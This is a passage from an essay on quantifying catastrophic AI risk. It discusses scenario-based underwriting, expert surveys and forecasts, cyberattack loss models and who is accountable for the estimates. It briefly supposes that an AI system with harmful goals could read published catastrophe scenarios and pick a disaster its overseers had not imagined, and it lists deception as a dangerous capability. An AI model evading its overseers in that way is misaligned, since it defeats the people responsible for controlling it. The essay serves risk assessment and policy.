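The method deliberately ignores the first two terms, which describe slow changes, so it leaves out harm that builds up gradually, much as California's single-incident condition does. This leaves the expected catastrophic loss per year, *λ* × *ξ*, which the agency adds up over every kind of catastrophe that people have observed or imagined so far.

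Suppose AI incidents causing an average of $100 million in damage happen once every two years, and none has cost $1 billion or more. The expected loss from these incidents is $50 million a year. The agency then adds three imagined catastrophes of different kinds, with invented numbers.

| Catastrophes counted | Expected loss per year | Chance of a loss of $1 billion or more | Chance of a loss of $100 billion or more |
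|---|---|---|---|
| Observed incidents only | $50 million | 0 | 0 |
| Add a $5 billion power failure, 1 in 100 per year | $100 million | 1 in 100 | 0 |
| Add a $200 billion epidemic, 1 in 2,000 per year | $200 million | 1 in 95 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Add a $1 trillion loss of control, 1 in 10,000 per year | $300 million | 1 in 94 | 1 in 1,700 |

The last two scenarios barely change the chance of losing $1 billion, but they account for two thirds of the expected loss.

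An analyst who never writes scenarios might still notice some of these dangers. If *π* is the share noticed, the analyst's estimate is too low by (1 − *π*) × *λ* × *ξ* for each imagined catastrophe. The three catastrophes in the table add $250 million a year. An analyst who notices a tenth of that would put the total at $75 million, $225 million less than the agency's figure.

This does not prove the agency is closer to the truth. The formula measures the analyst's error against the agency's estimate, and the model assumes the underwriters' errors about the size of losses average out to zero. If they all make the same mistake, further rounds won't remove it. In the example, the total would fall to $201 million if the odds of the $1 trillion loss were changed to 1 in 1 million, and rise to $10.2 billion if they were changed to 1 in 100.

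### Whether vivid stories inflate the estimates

Adding detail can make a story more convincing, but it also makes the story less likely. There is almost no chance that a bomb will go off at one street corner at 11 a.m. on one particular day, so the underwriter has to estimate the odds of a class of similar attacks. That class might include any bomb in Atlanta or only radioactive ones. Carpenter and colleagues ask which details matter for the estimate but leave the question open.

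How the agency classifies scenarios also affects the estimated loss, because the proposal's formulas average scenarios of the same kind but add up scenarios of different kinds. Ten versions of a subway attack, each with an expected loss of $10 million a year, count as $10 million a year if the agency treats them as one kind and as $100 million if it treats them as ten.

Carpenter and colleagues also consider what happens if an alarming story leads underwriters to overestimate a risk so badly that a regulator bans the technology. They would keep the writers and the underwriters separate, so that the underwriters have no stake in the story and can give it a very low probability. Separation is sensible, but they assume in their model that underwriters become more skeptical as the imagined disaster gets worse, and they offer no experiment to show that people do this.

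Surveys give some reason to doubt it. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and answer again. In three rounds between September and November 2025, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm. The worst level meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

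On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level within five years if governments and companies took no new precautions. Dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, had the highest estimate, 21.5%. With practical, cost-effective precautions, that estimate fell to 12%, and no risk's estimate fell below 5%.

Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 18 risks into a single probability, because they did not ask about the combined probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 85%. The categories also overlap, since a bioweapon designed with AI could fall under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. An agency that added up separate scenarios would need to check for the same double counting.

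The experts may also have been unusually worried. Some had nominated themselves, and they rated the severity of risks only in their own fields. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, though at least one set the threshold at 800 million deaths, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

### How far experts agree

Estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe differ even more. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates of below 0.01% from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, 0.38% from a group of superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), and about 10% from the philosopher Toby Ord. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance at 99%, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025).

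People agree more when they have a historical record to start from. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* compares superforecasters with specialists in biological risk in the same tournament. The superforecasters generally gave lower odds of a biological catastrophe. But for catastrophes from natural diseases, which have caused many epidemics, the median estimates were 1% for the superforecasters and 0.85% for the specialists.

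Experts also disagree about how fast AI will improve, which affects any estimate of the harm it could do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI a 30% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2040, while another quarter gave it an 81% chance.

Asking about a narrower event and what would change the answer seems to work better. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median expert gave a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. This rose to 1.5% if AI models acquired certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The experts thought that safeguards such as screening orders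 for synthetic DNA would bring the risk back close to 0.3%. *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* reports that some of the capabilities already existed.

Forecasters later had a chance to check part of their reasoning by predicting the result of a randomized trial. The trial, run by an organization called Active Site, tested whether access to AI models improves people's laboratory skills. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters predicted the result better than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After the forecasters saw the trial results and one another's forecasts, their estimates of the risk of an outbreak in 2028 moved much closer together, and most fell slightly.

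This is encouraging for Carpenter's proposal, which also relies on people who are good at estimating but may know little about the technology. But the trial tested predictions about laboratory work and could not test predictions of an epidemic. A group that agrees more closely after sharing information may also still be wrong.

### Catastrophes that nobody has imagined

The agency's total leaves out any scenario it has not thought of, however many it writes. Carpenter and colleagues accept this, and expect writers to favor disasters that resemble those they already know. They recommend varied teams of writers, but even these would miss some catastrophes. They also worry that people who have written many scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate how much they have missed.

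Carpenter and colleagues' model treats catastrophes as independent, though one successful attack may inspire others and a power failure may shut down banks and transport. An AI system with harmful goals might also read the published scenarios and choose something its overseers had not imagined. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios secret for this reason, but outsiders could not then check the estimates for those scenarios.

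Exaggerated stories and missing ones push the total in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

### Models that link capability tests to losses

Other researchers start from what AI models can already do. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. Each calculates the expected yearly loss by multiplying four quantities: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes. The researchers asked how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve particular tasks in two standard hacking tests.

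Suppose 100 groups each make 50 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected loss is $50 million a year. If AI doubles all four quantities, the loss rises 16-fold to $800 million. Two experts who disagree by only a factor of two on each quantity can therefore differ by a factor of 16 on the total.

Murray and colleagues ran into this problem. Nine security experts made two rounds of estimates for ransomware attacks on small companies. Each expert had to supply about 50 estimates for ransomware alone, so the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate experts for the other eight kinds of attack. For ransomware, the simulated probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. In some cases, the two methods' estimates of the increase in total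 risk differed by more than a factor of ten.

The human experts were not always careful either. One gave an estimate that was a third of the figure for attacks without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that figure. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. They publish the numbers so that critics can see which of the four quantities they dispute.

They also favored kinds of attack that had been common. This gave them better data but left their models vulnerable to the Lucretius problem. *Dark Speculation* has the opposite weakness because it covers new disasters, for which there are hardly any data.

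Twenty-two experts discussed such methods at a workshop. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that many current methods may give only a lower bound, because they cover a fraction of the possible scenarios. Participants doubted that more detail would help. Doubling the quantities in a model from five to ten raises the number of pairs that might be related from ten to 45. Most models assume these quantities are unrelated, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. WASH-1400, the reactor safety study, had similar trouble with common-cause failures.

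The workshop report compares Murray's method with a Bayesian network, a map of causes in which the probability of each event depends on the events leading to it. A network can include defenses as well as attacks, and its designers want it to show when a risk has crossed a threshold that should trigger an audit or a pause. But a network requires many more estimates than Murray's method, and experts have to supply most of them.

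Neither method has a record of AI catastrophes to check its results against, whereas an insurer can compare a flood model with past floods. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model, for example by running a trial to measure how much AI helps a beginner with one step of an attack.

### Who would be accountable for the number

Carpenter and colleagues don't settle who would run the agency or who would have to defend its estimates. An underwriter who misjudges the risk of house fires costs an employer money, and soon finds out. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), private insurers could just about cover losses in the low tens of billions of dollars, but anything much larger is all but uninsurable. For a trillion-dollar catastrophe, the underwriters' estimates would therefore be expert opinions, and nobody would lose money if they were wrong. Some insurers are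 also avoiding smaller AI risks. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) finds that insurers are selling more policies written for AI while adding AI exclusions to older kinds.

On accountability, some workshop participants thought that developers should build the first version of a risk model and that outside evaluators should challenge it with their own information. Participants also said that a firm that sells services to a developer should not later audit that developer. Jackson and colleagues also discuss an international body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which compares many independent models, but note that governments have pressured the panel to accept cautious findings.

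A regulator that relies on such an estimate should have to defend it. It should publish every underwriter's figures and reasons, and name the people who chose the scenarios and decided how to combine the results. Publishing only the average would hide the disagreement among underwriters that a court most needs to see.

### Using a range that spans several orders of magnitude

Suppose underwriters agree that a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, but put its yearly probability anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1 million. A safeguard that halves the risk is then worth between $50,000 and $50 million a year. As with the trillion-dollar accident, this range is enough to decide whether to buy the safeguard only if it costs less than $50,000 or more than $50 million a year.

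The regulator can still choose between two safeguards that cost the same. If one halves the risk and the other reduces it by a tenth, the first prevents five times as much harm, whatever the true probability is. Jackson and colleagues therefore consider it a good sign when models that disagree about the size of a loss rank the safeguards in the same order. The ranking doesn't show whether either safeguard is worth buying.

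A regulator checking whether a developer has stayed below a maximum acceptable risk should use the high end of the range, since the low end may be low only because scenarios are missing. The low end may be good enough for deciding which danger to study first.

The range can also show which question to research next. Suppose the experts in this example disagree by a factor of 100 about how much AI helps a beginner make a virus, and by a factor of 10 about how many groups would try. A laboratory trial that settled the first question would shrink the range from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 10. Workshop participants generally wanted estimates to be updated in response to new evidence, such as the release of a much more capable model, as well as on a fixed schedule.

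Legislators can make some decisions knowing only how large a loss could be. In 1957 Congress decided who would pay for a reactor accident, although it had no reliable estimate of the probability of one. Detailed AI scenarios could help legislators decide who would pay for AI losses too large for private insurers. Underwriters already know how to estimate the cost of a disaster once someone has described it.
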